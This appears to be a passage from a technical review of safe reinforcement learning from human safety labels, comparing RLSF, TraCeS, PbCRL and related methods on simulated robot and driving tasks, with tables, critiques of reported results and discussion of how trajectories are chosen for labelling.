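The reference agent uses PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that raises the penalty on cost while the agent exceeds the limit. RLSF trains its agents with the same algorithm, but on the learned cost. The table gives violations as a share of steps for the first seven tasks and as average cost per episode for the other four.

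| Task | Steps per label | Labelled episodes | Return, cost known | Return, RLSF | Violations, cost known | Violations, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Biased Pendulum | 1,000 | 3,939 | 717 | 721 | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 1,000 | 647 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 3.91% | 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 4,113 | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
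| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,925 | 1,705 | 1,409 | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | 1 | 7,892 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | 1 | 3,867 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (limit 35) | 1 | 6,409 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 30.5 |
| Car Push (limit 35) | 1 | 3,368 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 27.7 |

Chirra and colleagues count seven tasks on which RLSF reaches about 80% of the reference return. It reaches 80% on six of them and 76% on the seventh, HalfCheetah, but only about half on the two Push tasks. The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because it sets the average of six RLSF runs against the best single run of the reference agent. The gap therefore reflects both the luck of that run and the effect of the learned cost, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

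Although the violation rate on Point Circle was only 1.9%, that is about nine unsafe steps in each 500-step episode, on a task that permits none. The guarantee discussed earlier would exclude these violations, and the labels here followed the rule it requires, so the remaining possible causes are the network's errors and the training algorithm. The algorithm is probably part of the explanation, since the reference agent was given the true cost and still averaged two unsafe steps per episode.

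Chirra and colleagues also ran two methods that learn directly from trajectory labels, imitating good trajectories and avoiding bad ones, without estimating step costs. Both received a label for every trajectory, roughly ten thousand in all, and did badly. One broke the limit on 93% of steps in Blocked Swimmer. The other never exceeded the speed limit in HalfCheetah but earned a return of only 257. On the seven tasks with episode labels, this is good evidence that estimating step costs is worthwhile. The evidence is much weaker on Goal and Push, where RLSF had a label for every step and the other two methods had one per trajectory.

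The driving scenarios were a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. A step was unsafe if the car left the road, drove backwards, broke the speed limit or came too close to another vehicle. RLSF was about as safe as the agent given this cost and much safer than an agent trained on reward alone. The reward included penalties of 1 for leaving the road and 100 for a collision, but these weren't enough to make the car drive safely. RLSF again used a label for each step, because an untrained driver would have made every long segment unsafe. With episodes of up to 100 steps, the blocked-road scenario used as many as 624,000 labels.

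### Brief collisions and long labels

Goal and Push needed step labels for a different reason. The obstacles are small, so the robot touches them only briefly, and labelling a whole episode "unsafe" would mark a thousand steps as unsafe for a collision that lasted a few. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments on Point Goal, the learned cost was far too high and the agent's performance dropped sharply. The same change did much less harm on Point Circle. The Goal results in the table therefore use step labels. Labelling every step of 7,892 episodes takes 7.9 million judgements, and the number was reduced only by leaving other episodes unlabelled.

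RLSF did poorly on such tasks with coarse labels when another group later tested it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) ran the published RLSF code with trajectory-level labels and averaged five runs. In Button, the third task below, the robot has to reach the right button while avoiding obstacles.

| Task | Limit | Return, cost known | Return, RLSF | True cost, RLSF | Learned cost, RLSF |
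|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 89.5 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 20.1 | 80.5 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 | −2.0 | 4.3 | 78.0 |

The overestimation bias can be measured directly on Goal, where the final agent took about eight unsafe steps per episode but the learned cost function counted about 90. At least 81 safe steps in every thousand must therefore have had a learned cost of 1. An error on 8% of steps was enough to keep the learned cost above the limit of 20. PPO-Lagrangian keeps raising the penalty while the learned cost exceeds the limit, so the reward would have had less and less influence on training, which may explain the negative return on Button.

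The labels were probably lenient, because Li and colleagues call a trajectory safe if its total cost is within the limit, whereas under RLSF's rule a single unsafe step makes it unsafe. The extra "safe" labels should have made the bias smaller.

On three running tasks with a limit of 5, RLSF did much better, reaching 79% to 82% of the return of the agent that knew the cost. SafeMIL also did best on tasks with speed limits. This may be because a robot that breaks a speed limit tends to run fast for much of the episode, so an "unsafe" label on the whole episode is correct for many of its steps.

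### Good verdicts from bad step costs

On Goal, RLSF's network classified 83% of trajectories correctly, even though its step costs added up to several times the true total. Li and colleagues computed the accuracy by adding up the network's graded scores for the steps, before the cut at ½ turned them into costs of 0 or 1, but the agent trained on the costs after the cut. The gap between the two results supports the earlier argument that the cut causes much of the bias.

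A second method in the same experiments erred in the opposite direction. It learned from comparisons between trajectories as well as safe-or-unsafe verdicts, could give each step a cost of any size, and fixed the limit at zero. On Goal, it classified 85% of trajectories correctly, and its agent ended with an average learned cost of 0.1, just above that limit. But the agent's true cost was 27.0, against a true limit of 20. The agent also exceeded the true limits on Push (41.9 against 35) and Button (50.8 against 40).

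Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the cost distribution. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more, so a few episodes have enormous costs and raise the average. Verdicts and comparisons show which episodes are worse, but not by how much. If one episode has a cost of 30 and another has a cost of 300, both are labeled "unsafe" and the second is labeled worse. A model that scores them 1 and 2 fits those labels, but the average of such scores understates the true average cost.

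Their own method, PbCRL, changes the loss for unsafe trajectories. If *Ĉ*(*τ*) is the learned total cost of a trajectory and *σ* the sigmoid function, the two versions are

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad -\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big).$$

The second version pushes unsafe trajectories above a margin *δ* instead of just above zero. With a margin of 1, the agents' true costs were 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5 on the three tasks, all just inside the limits. Their returns on Goal and Button were close to those of the agent trained with the true cost. With a margin of 2, the agents became too cautious.

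The margin has no natural size, though. The labels in this test also came from unusually helpful trajectories. Of PbCRL's 20,000 queries, 18,000 used trajectories from an agent trained on the true cost. Such an agent spends much of its training near the limit, where a label is most informative. A project that had to learn its cost from people wouldn't have the true cost to train that agent on.

### Moving the limit to correct the bias

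Chirra and colleagues tested their looser limit on Car Circle, where the return was only 65% of the reference. Performance improved, and adding a larger constant to the limit worked better than adding a smaller one.

No single constant allowance is right throughout training, because the bias depends on which safe steps the policy visits and so changes as the policy changes. An allowance that suits an unskilled agent early in training may be too large for a later one. Once the allowance exceeds the bias, the agent can satisfy the learned limit while violating the true one.

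Li and colleagues tried the reverse correction on the method that underestimated costs, lowering its training limit on Goal from 20 to 18, 15 and 10. The true cost fell, but they report a worse balance of reward and safety than with PbCRL. They also point out that a designer often has no explicit limit to adjust, because the limit exists only in the labellers' verdicts. Either correction also needs to be checked. An experimenter can read the true cost from the simulator, but a designer who relies on people would need new verdicts on the trained agent for every value tried.

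### Using the cost with another robot body

Reusing one cost function across several robots would reduce the number of labels needed. Chirra and colleagues learned cost functions with Point, a simple robot, and used them unchanged to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control. They excluded sensor readings about the robot's own body from the cost function's inputs, so the cost could depend only on what the robot detected around it, such as boundaries and obstacles. Each result below is an average of three runs.

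| Doggo's task | Return, true cost | Return, transferred cost | Violations, true cost | Violations, transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal (limit 40) | 1.45 | 1.20 | 40.9 | 37.3 |

Doggo was at least as safe when trained with the transferred cost as with the true cost, but its return was 26% lower on Circle and 17% lower on Goal. Chirra and colleagues call the performance comparable, which overstates the Circle result. The Goal cost was learned from step labels, so only Circle tests whether a cost learned from episode labels transfers. The lower return and violation rate on Circle are what an overestimated cost would produce.

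Ray and colleagues conjectured that a learned cost can still apply when the task changes. The result also supports only part of this conjecture, because the robot's body changed but the task and the hazards stayed the same. A speed limit probably wouldn't transfer this way, since the robot's speed is one of the readings the cost function left out.

### TraCeS with a hidden limit

TraCeS, unlike RLSF, isn't given the limit. In Low and colleagues' main experiments, the hidden limit was 25 unsafe steps, and the script approved a trajectory up to a given step if its cost so far was within that limit. Four tasks involve running with a speed limit, four are versions of Circle, and four require a robot to run between safety boundaries.

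The table shows the results with 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, averaged over eight runs. Unlike Chirra and colleagues, Low and colleagues also averaged the reference agent's runs. The last column shows results for the simpler baseline that learns a cost and a limit separately.

| Task | Return, cost known | Return, TraCeS | Cost, cost known | Cost, TraCeS | Cost, simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
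| PointCircle1 | 46.6 | 41.4 | 21.5 | 23.6 | 82.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 22.1 | 39.3 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 | 15.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 29.8 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 77.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 | 2,522 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 39.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2,086 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 102.2 |
| Hopper | 1,046 | 1,426 | 29.1 | 18.0 | 486.7 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 1,657 | 10.3 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
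| AntRun | 684 | 494 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 34.2 |
| BallRun | 580 | 414 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 22.5 |
| CarRun | 578 | 566 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 8.0 |
| DroneRun | 459 | 423 | 33.2 | 7.8 | 45.8 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. The baseline exceeded the limit on ten, and even the reference agent, which knew the cost, exceeded it on five. TraCeS earned 70% to 98% of the reference agent's return on most tasks, but slightly less than 70% on HalfCheetah and 62% on Walker2d, the lowest. On those two tasks it also had more violations than the reference agent, so excessive caution can't fully explain its lower returns. With more labelled trajectories (2,600 to 8,800, depending on the task), its return rose to 2,211 on Walker2d and 2,885 on Ant, and its average cost stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks.

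On PointCircle1, PointCircle2 and CarCircle2, at least one trained agent must have exceeded the limit, even though the average cost was below it. On PointCircle2, for example, the eight runs had an average cost of 22.1 and a standard deviation of 17.7. They couldn't have varied that much around that average if they had all stayed between 0 and 25. Low and colleagues also don't report the share of episodes within the limit, so readers can't check whether the agents meet the condition that TraCeS imposes in training, that 90% of trajectories be acceptable.

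The experiments varied the required share on four tasks. Raising it from 80% to 99% shrinks the surrogate budget by a factor of 22, yet the average cost fell by only four to nine steps on three tasks and hardly changed on Ant. At 50%, the average cost was above 25 on all four tasks, ranging from 27.3 on Ant to 49.1 on Hopper.

### Fifty verdicts in one labelled trajectory

Each labelled trajectory received many verdicts, according to the experimental details in the appendix. On the tasks with 1,000 steps, the script gave a verdict every 20 steps, or 50 per trajectory. Each Circle trajectory received 25 verdicts, and each BallRun trajectory received 20. On the other three Run tasks, the script gave a verdict every 5 steps, or 40 per trajectory. A run on Ant with 1,000 labelled trajectories therefore used 50,000 verdicts.

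Low and colleagues also count only the trajectories used to retrain the estimator after policy training began. They had already trained it on labelled trajectories from an existing dataset, so it could classify 89% to 97% of trajectories correctly at the start of policy training. In a separate test without this pretraining, the agents still averaged less than 25 on all four tasks, with somewhat lower returns than in the main experiments. The method can therefore work without pretraining, but Low and colleagues don't report how many labels that test used.

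Giving 50 verdicts on a trajectory might take a human reviewer little more effort than giving one. Violations are irreversible in TraCeS, so reporting when the violation began determines all 50 verdicts. If a trajectory became unacceptable at step 613, for example, the 30 checkpoints up to step 600 are acceptable and the 20 from step 620 onwards are not. The first rejection can fall at any of the 50 checkpoints or not occur at all, so there are only 51 possible patterns, and the 50 verdicts together carry less than six bits of information.

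Identifying when a violation occurred is still harder for a reviewer than giving a verdict at the end. It is easy if the violation is a crash. But if some unsafe behaviour is allowed, as under the hidden limit of 25 unsafe steps, the reviewer has to notice when the total exceeds the limit, and few people could place the 26th unsafe step within 20 steps of where it occurred.

### Wider spacing and a single final verdict

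To see how much the checkpoints matter, Low and colleagues spaced them further apart while keeping 1,000 labelled trajectories. They also tried a single verdict at the end of each episode, with 5,000 trajectories. The table gives the average cost, with the return in brackets. A dash means they didn't report a result.

| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
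| Ant | 16.3 (2,522) | 14.3 (2,767) | 14.0 (2,803) | 16.6 (2,519) |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 (2,086) | 28.3 (2,131) | 22.6 (1,991) | 50.8 (1,530) |
| Hopper | 18.0 (1,426) | 24.5 (1,505) | 26.3 (1,502) | – |
| Walker2d | 22.6 (1,657) | 29.6 (1,398) | 28.0 (1,380) | – |
| Verdicts per run | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Ant had slightly lower cost and slightly higher return with fewer checkpoints. Walker2d exceeded the limit at both wider spacings and lost a sixth of its return. Low and colleagues suggest that good walking in this task happens close to the limit, where small errors in the learned cost matter more. HalfCheetah exceeded the limit at 40 steps but not at 100, probably by chance, since an effect of spacing should also appear at 100. Some of the other differences are no larger than those caused by incidental settings. For example, changing the minimum for the logarithm of each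 step's factor from −7 to −10 raised Ant's return from 2,522 to 2,918.

With a single final verdict, the cost on HalfCheetah was twice the limit and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 51.6. The cost on AntRun was just above the limit, at 26.6. On CarRun the cost was well below the limit, at 6.2, and the agent kept 90% of the return it had with checkpoints.

On Ant, 5,000 final verdicts matched 50,000 checkpoint verdicts, but the reviewer would have had to watch five times as many episodes to give the final verdicts. Watching would usually take most of the reviewer's time, so checkpoints would usually be faster, even on Ant, where the final verdict worked best.

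### Wrong verdicts

Low and colleagues also made the script give wrong labels at random during and after pretraining, again with 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. The table shows average cost, with the return in brackets.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 (2,522) | 15.9 (2,607) | 24.4 (2,293) | 17.2 (2,346) |
| Hopper | 18.0 (1,426) | 33.9 (1,344) | 27.3 (1,373) | 49.0 (1,310) |
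| AntRun | 23.0 (494) | 21.0 (469) | 18.8 (364) | 25.8 (310) |
| CarRun | 21.4 (566) | 17.8 (544) | 11.7 (532) | 27.4 (457) |

Low and colleagues conclude that costs stay near or below the limit in all four tasks when up to 10% of verdicts are wrong, but this holds for only three of them. With just 5% of verdicts wrong, Hopper's cost averaged 33.9, which is 36% above the limit of 25. That excess is only a little more than one standard error, so it could be due to chance, but results this noisy can't establish robustness either. With 20% of verdicts wrong, three of the four tasks exceeded the limit, and Hopper's cost was almost twice the limit.

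Caution is clearest in the AntRun results, where the return fell by 37% as the label error rate rose to 20%. This caution didn't make the agent safer, since the cost was higher at a 20% error rate than with perfect labels.

These simulated errors are also probably easier to learn from than human errors, because the noise applies to each checkpoint verdict separately. With 50 checkpoints and a 5% error rate, 92% of trajectories contain at least one wrong verdict, but most of these errors are conspicuous because the neighbouring verdicts contradict them. For example, a rejection at step 200 is inconsistent with an approval at step 220, since a violation can't be undone. A reviewer who notices a violation 100 steps late gets five consecutive verdicts wrong, but the sequence is still consistent, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

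### RLSF and TraCeS on the same labels

Low and colleagues ran RLSF on eight tasks with the same kind of checkpoint labels as TraCeS and gave it the limit of 25. Neither method had a fixed number of labelled trajectories in these runs.

| Task | Cost, RLSF | Cost, TraCeS | Return, RLSF | Return, TraCeS | Labelled trajectories, RLSF | Labelled trajectories, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 1.6 | 16.2 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
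| PointCircle2 | 2.6 | 19.8 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 3,422 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 33.8 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 7,601 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 5.8 | 19.5 | 2,221 | 2,885 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 22.4 | 2,469 | 2,373 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 20.4 | 17.1 | 1,578 | 1,611 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 0.3 | 24.1 | 2,798 | 2,211 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

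RLSF ended far below the permitted cost on five of the eight tasks, as expected from its tendency to overestimate. Among these five, its return was much lower than that of TraCeS only on Ant. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF earned more than TraCeS with almost no violations. A runner allowed to exceed the speed limit on 25 of 1,000 steps loses very little return by staying just below the limit throughout. RLSF used nearly three times as many labelled trajectories as TraCeS on Walker2d, but this doesn't fully explain its higher return there. When Low and colleagues gave TraCeS 10,000 labelled trajectories, its return rose only to 2,329.

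The exception is CarCircle1, where RLSF averaged 33.8. This is possible because RLSF's guarantee doesn't cover labels given under the threshold rule. Suppose a car crosses the boundary at step 100, stays outside through step 130 and then has no more unsafe steps through step 500. Its 26th unsafe step is step 125, so the checkpoint at step 120 is acceptable and every later one is not. If RLSF copies each verdict to the 20 steps before it, 21 unsafe steps are labeled "safe" and 370 harmless steps are labeled "unsafe". The first error makes the learned cost too low and the second makes it too high, so the same labels could produce both the 1.6 on PointCircle1 and the 33.8 on CarCircle1.

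The runs on CarCircle1 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41.7. So did those on Hopper, although their average was below the limit. Hopper's average of 20.4 and standard deviation of 44.2 would result, for example, if seven agents averaged about 5 unsafe steps per episode and the eighth about 130. TraCeS varied much less between runs on both tasks.

Doubling the hidden limit to 50 changed little. On Ant, RLSF had an average cost of only 4.4 and a return of 1,737, while TraCeS had a cost of 38.9 and a return of 2,524. On Hopper, RLSF again had a higher average cost than TraCeS (52.7 compared with 47.9), and its cost again varied widely between runs.

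Low and colleagues also compared the step costs that TraCeS learned with the true ones. The learned cost peaked close to the step at which the true total passed 25, and was lower than average on harmless steps. This shows that the estimator locates the moment of rejection from much coarser labels. Low and colleagues also took this as a sign that TraCeS finds what drove the rejection, but the perfect estimator described earlier, which assigns cost only to the 26th unsafe step, would produce the same two results. They therefore don't show whether TraCeS assigns any cost to the earlier violations.

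## Simulations of choosing which trajectories to label

The program can also save the reviewer time by showing her fewer trajectories. After a round of training, it might have 100 new drives and show her 10. The simplest rule picks those 10 at random. Other rules try to pick the drives whose labels would improve the cost function most. Chirra and colleagues note that finding the most informative set is too hard to compute, so every practical rule uses a substitute. In simulations, these rules usually do better than random choice, but the gain was only modest in the broadest test with learned costs.

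### Choosing the doubtful trajectories

One family of rules selects the trajectories on which the cost model is least certain. If *p* is the estimated probability that a step is safe, its entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 at *p* = ½, 0.08 at *p* = 0.99, and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. Chirra and colleagues tested a version that averages the entropy over all the steps of a trajectory and selects the trajectories with the highest averages. Averaging can hide a single doubtful moment. If a 500-step drive has one step, an overtake, rated 50% safe and no doubt about any other step, its average is 0.002. A drive with every step rated 99% safe averages 0.08, so the reviewer would see it first.

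Entropy also doesn't distinguish missing labels from conflicting ones. Under RLSF, a safe step that occurs equally often in safe and unsafe segments has an estimate of ½ no matter how many labels there are. An entropy rule would keep selecting drives that contain that step, even though more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

Ensemble disagreement avoids this problem. The program trains several networks on the same labels and selects the trajectories on which their predictions differ most. If three networks all estimate ½ for a trajectory, the program skips it. If they estimate 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is still ½, but another label might resolve the disagreement. Training several networks takes extra computation, so Chirra and colleagues looked for a rule that needs less.

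### RLSF's rule for unfamiliar trajectories

RLSF selects trajectories that contain enough states the reviewer hasn't yet labelled. Since a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, the method first groups similar states:

1. It turns each state *s* into a code of *n* plus and minus signs, *φ*(*s*) = sgn(*As*), where *A* is a matrix of random numbers.
2. It counts how often each code has occurred in labelled trajectories.
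3. After each round, it finds the states in each new trajectory whose code has a count of zero.
4. It shows the reviewer every trajectory with at least *e* such states, and adds the states of that trajectory to the counts.

The paper's pseudocode prints the test in step 3 the wrong way round, which would select familiar trajectories, but its text is clear.

The code depends only on the direction of the state vector, so doubling every sensor reading leaves the code unchanged. Two states 10 degrees apart have a 56% chance of sharing the same 10-sign code, but only a 6% chance of sharing the same 50-sign code. So *n* sets how different a state must be to count as new. Chirra and colleagues also tried counting pairs of states and actions, but performance got worse.

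The rule assumes that the cost model makes more mistakes in states it hasn't been trained on. To check this, the researchers trained the model for 250,000 steps and tested it on the next 50,000. It was less accurate on the unfamiliar trajectories. But they scored each step against the label of its whole trajectory, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct classifications of safe steps in unsafe trajectories.

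### How many labels to spend in each round

Random and entropy-based selection need a schedule that sets the number of labels per round. A uniform schedule uses the same number in every round, and a decreasing schedule uses a number proportional to 1/*t* in round *t*. With 500 labels and 100 rounds, the uniform schedule gives five labels to every round. The decreasing schedule gives 96 to the first round, 48 to the second and one to the last, so the first seven rounds use half the labels. RLSF has no separate schedule, because the number of unfamiliar trajectories falls by itself as training goes on.

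Chirra and colleagues compared the rules over three runs. Entropy did better than random choice, and the decreasing schedule did better than the uniform one. RLSF's rule did best, with about 1,950 labelled trajectories against a budget of 2,000 for each of the other rules. But it determines both how many trajectories to label in each round and which ones, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. Testing random selection with the same number of labels per round as RLSF would have separated the two effects.

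RLSF's rule would also be awkward for a project with a fixed labelling budget, because the number of trajectories to be labelled isn't known in advance. On Point Circle the average was 890, with a standard error of 185, so individual runs must have differed by hundreds.

### The coefficient of variation

TraCeS gives each step a probability distribution for its surrogate cost *C̃*_t instead of a single number. It ranks trajectories by the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the total cost divided by its mean:

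$$\mathrm{CV}(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \operatorname{Var}[\tilde C_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\tilde C_t]} .$$

The variances add up because the model draws the noise for each step independently. The reviewer labels the trajectories with the highest CVs, provided those CVs are above a set minimum. The program retrains the estimator once it has at least 20 newly labeled trajectories.

Dividing by the mean can make the rule choose drives whose verdicts are easy to predict. Suppose drive A has an average surrogate cost of 0.7 (a 50% chance of acceptance) and a standard deviation of 0.14, while drive B has an average of 0.01 (a 99% chance) and a standard deviation of 0.01. The verdict on A is much harder to predict, but its CV is 0.2 and B's is 1, so the reviewer sees B. The rule may therefore catch violations in drives that look safe, but use many labels that only confirm the estimate.

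The CV is also higher when the cost is concentrated on a few steps. If 1,000 steps have equal average costs and each has a CV of 1, the trajectory's CV is 0.03, because the variations largely cancel. If one step carries nearly all the cost, the trajectory's CV is close to 1. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures dispersion and, unlike an ensemble, doesn't capture uncertainty from lack of data.

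### Selection against random choice on 12 tasks

To measure what the rule contributes, Low and colleagues replaced it with random selection and kept 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. The hidden limit was again 25.

| Task | Cost, random | Cost, highest CV | Change in return from using CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 17.0 | 23.6 | +3% |
| PointCircle2 | 17.0 | 22.1 | −3% |
| CarCircle1 | 15.3 | 13.3 | +3% |
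| CarCircle2 | 14.8 | 22.6 | +6% |
| Ant | 20.1 | 16.3 | +1% |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 21.3 | −3% |
| Hopper | 31.1 | 18.0 | +10% |
| Walker2d | 18.9 | 22.6 | +22% |
| AntRun | 24.6 | 23.0 | +8% |
| BallRun | 30.8 | 24.3 | +3% |
| CarRun | 20.0 | 21.4 | +1% |
| DroneRun | 10.2 | 7.8 | +3% |

Random selection exceeded the limit on Hopper and BallRun and met it on the other ten tasks, with a lower cost than the CV rule on five of them. Low and colleagues attribute the two failures to large, concentrated violations early in training, which make it important to label the right trajectories. The excess on Hopper is smaller than one standard error, so it could be chance. The excess on BallRun is 2.7 standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation, though one such result is less surprising among 12 tasks.

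The gain in return is more consistent. The CV rule had a higher return on ten tasks, typically by about 3%. Its cost was lower on six of those tasks and higher on the other four. On one task, it had both a lower return and a higher cost.

Labelling more trajectories often helped more than choosing them better. On Ant, selection added 24 to the return, while labelling about 4,700 trajectories instead of 1,000 added 363. On PointCircle2, tripling the number to 3,000 changed the return only from 39.5 to 39.9 and left the cost at 22, so better selection had little to improve. The experiment doesn't show how many labels selection saves, because it tested random choice at only one budget. Pretraining may have reduced the benefit, since the estimator already classified most trajectories correctly before selection began. Still, even a small gain takes almost no extra computation, because the CV uses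 numbers that the estimator already produces.

### Using trajectories that nobody labelled

Unlabelled trajectories still help to train the agent, because the learned cost function scores them too. *PEBBLE* (2021), which learns a reward function from comparisons between short clips, also reuses the agent's past experience. It recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever new labels change the reward function, so that the agent doesn't learn from outdated rewards. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores without labels, because clips of random movement give a reviewer little to compare.

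*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) goes further and uses unlabelled clips to train the reward function itself. For a pair of clips with learned total rewards *R̂*₀ and *R̂*₁, the model's probability that the second is better is *μ*(*R̂*₁ − *R̂*₀), where *μ* is the sigmoid. If the model gives either clip in an unlabelled pair a high enough probability of being better, SURF uses that prediction as a label, called a pseudo-label. The threshold is 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task, which requires a gap of at least 4.6 or 6.9 between the totals. Pseudo-labels therefore reinforce distinctions the model already makes and leave out close cases.

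SURF's second technique, cropping, cuts a shorter stretch of the same random length from each clip in a pair and keeps the original label. This assumes that a person who prefers one clip would usually still prefer it after a slight shift or cut.

With 400 comparisons, a simulated robot arm trained with SURF learned to open a window as well as one given the true reward, while PEBBLE was far behind. Park and colleagues say PEBBLE needs 2,500 comparisons, about six times as many, but that number comes from PEBBLE's original experiments, not a controlled test against SURF. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 comparisons. Scripts made all the comparisons, and the results are averages of five runs. Park and colleagues also say 100 or 1,000 comparisons take only a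 few minutes of human time, but at five seconds each, 1,000 would take about 83 minutes.

Cropping carries over only partly to safety verdicts. A "safe" label stays correct after cropping because any part of a safe drive is also safe, but an "unsafe" label becomes wrong if the crop leaves out every unsafe step. If a 500-step drive has one unsafe step, a random 400-step crop misses it about 20% of the time on average.

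### Query rules since 2021

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for comparing query rules and other design choices, using scripts that imitate human failings. One script gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another gives no answer when both clips are poor. On a four-legged walking task, skipping such pairs worked better than answering every comparison perfectly, so removing unhelpful queries can matter more than getting every answer right. When answers could be wrong, both algorithms tested often did badly, even though both selected their queries by ensemble disagreement.

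According to *SENIOR* (2025), rules that select uncertain or varied clips do better than random selection on complex tasks. The paper also describes a weakness of such rules called query-policy misalignment, where a rule that searches all stored experience may select clips of behaviour the agent has since abandoned. For example, if a car has stopped driving on the pavement, labelling its old pavement drives does little to improve its current behaviour. The QPA method therefore selects clips from recent experience. RLSF and TraCeS largely avoid the problem because they choose among newly collected trajectories.

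The older methods are still the standard baselines. *PB²* (2025) compares its method with PEBBLE, QPA and two others on simulated walking tasks and on navigation tasks with only 4 to 20 comparisons. A script still provides the labels. It chooses the clip with the higher true return, or chooses at random when the two returns are close. *PRIMT* (2025) builds every method it tests on PEBBLE and selects the most uncertain pairs, using at most 20,000 labels.

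### Errors that selection introduces

Choosing which trajectories to label can distort the learned cost even when every label is correct. Suppose a harmless lane change occurs in 100 drives, 80 of them safe and 20 unsafe. If the reviewer labels all the drives, or a large random sample of them, RLSF estimates the probability that the lane change is safe at about 0.8. If the selection rule picks all 20 unsafe drives but only 10 of the safe ones, the estimate falls to 10/30, or about 0.33, and the learned cost becomes 1. TraCeS is less prone to this error because it estimates the probability of a verdict given the whole trajectory. The selection doesn't change that probability, although a small network may still fit the selected trajectories well and the others poorly.

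Decreasing schedules can strengthen the distortion because they use most labels early, when the agent is least safe, and leave few for the later, safer drives that would correct the learned cost. In Chirra and colleagues' simulations, the benefit of early labels apparently outweighed this effect.

Rules based on uncertainty also miss confident mistakes. If a model rates a dangerous manoeuvre 99.9% safe, the entropy of its prediction is low, and networks trained on the same labels may all make the same mistake and so not disagree. RLSF's rule can miss a danger that is new but brief. If *e* is 20, the reviewer won't be shown a drive on a familiar road with a five-step collision, because it contains too few new states. If she overlooks a violation the first time, its states count as familiar from then on.

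A simple safeguard is to choose some of the trajectories to label at random. If the model correctly predicts the reviewer's verdicts on all of 100 random drives, its error rate on such drives is probably below 3%. Drives chosen because the model is uncertain about them can't support that estimate. But even random selection can't reveal mistakes about behaviour that the agent avoids because the learned cost is too high.

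Pseudo-labels can also train the model on its own mistakes. Suppose SURF has 400 real labels and 4,000 pseudo-labels, each with at least 99% confidence. At most about 40 pseudo-labels are wrong if that confidence is justified, but if the model is right only 90% of the time, 400 are wrong, as many as there are real labels. Park and colleagues use the high threshold to guard against this, and performance fell when they lowered it to 95%. Konyushkova and colleagues use a split-half correction, in which no classifier relabels its own training data.

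Neither RLSF nor TraCeS uses pseudo-labels, and adding them to RLSF could make its overestimation worse. In the earlier example with 20-step segments and 10% of steps unsafe, RLSF's estimate of the probability that a safe step is safe is only 0.14. The product of 20 such estimates is nearly zero, so even a segment with no violations would be confidently pseudo-labeled "unsafe". Training on that label would lower the estimates for its safe steps further.

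## Studies with human labellers

Besides their simulations, Low and colleagues ran a small test with a human labeller, comparing TraCeS with RLSF and with the simpler baseline that learns a cost and a limit separately.

### A person judges whether a robot falls

The robot was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that can tip over forwards or backwards, and its goal was to stay upright for 150 steps. An annotator watched each trajectory and marked it as a violation if the robot fell. The researchers switched off the task reward, so the agents learned only from these labels. Each method trained three agents from different random seeds, with 100 labelled trajectories per agent. The annotator then judged 10 new trajectories from each agent without knowing which method had produced them.

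The paper reports only averages and standard deviations, but with 10 trajectories per agent these fit just one set of counts.

| Method | Trajectories without a fall, for each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 9, 6 and 5 out of 10 | 20 out of 30 (66.7%) |
| RLSF | 6, 5 and 4 out of 10 | 15 out of 30 (50.0%) |
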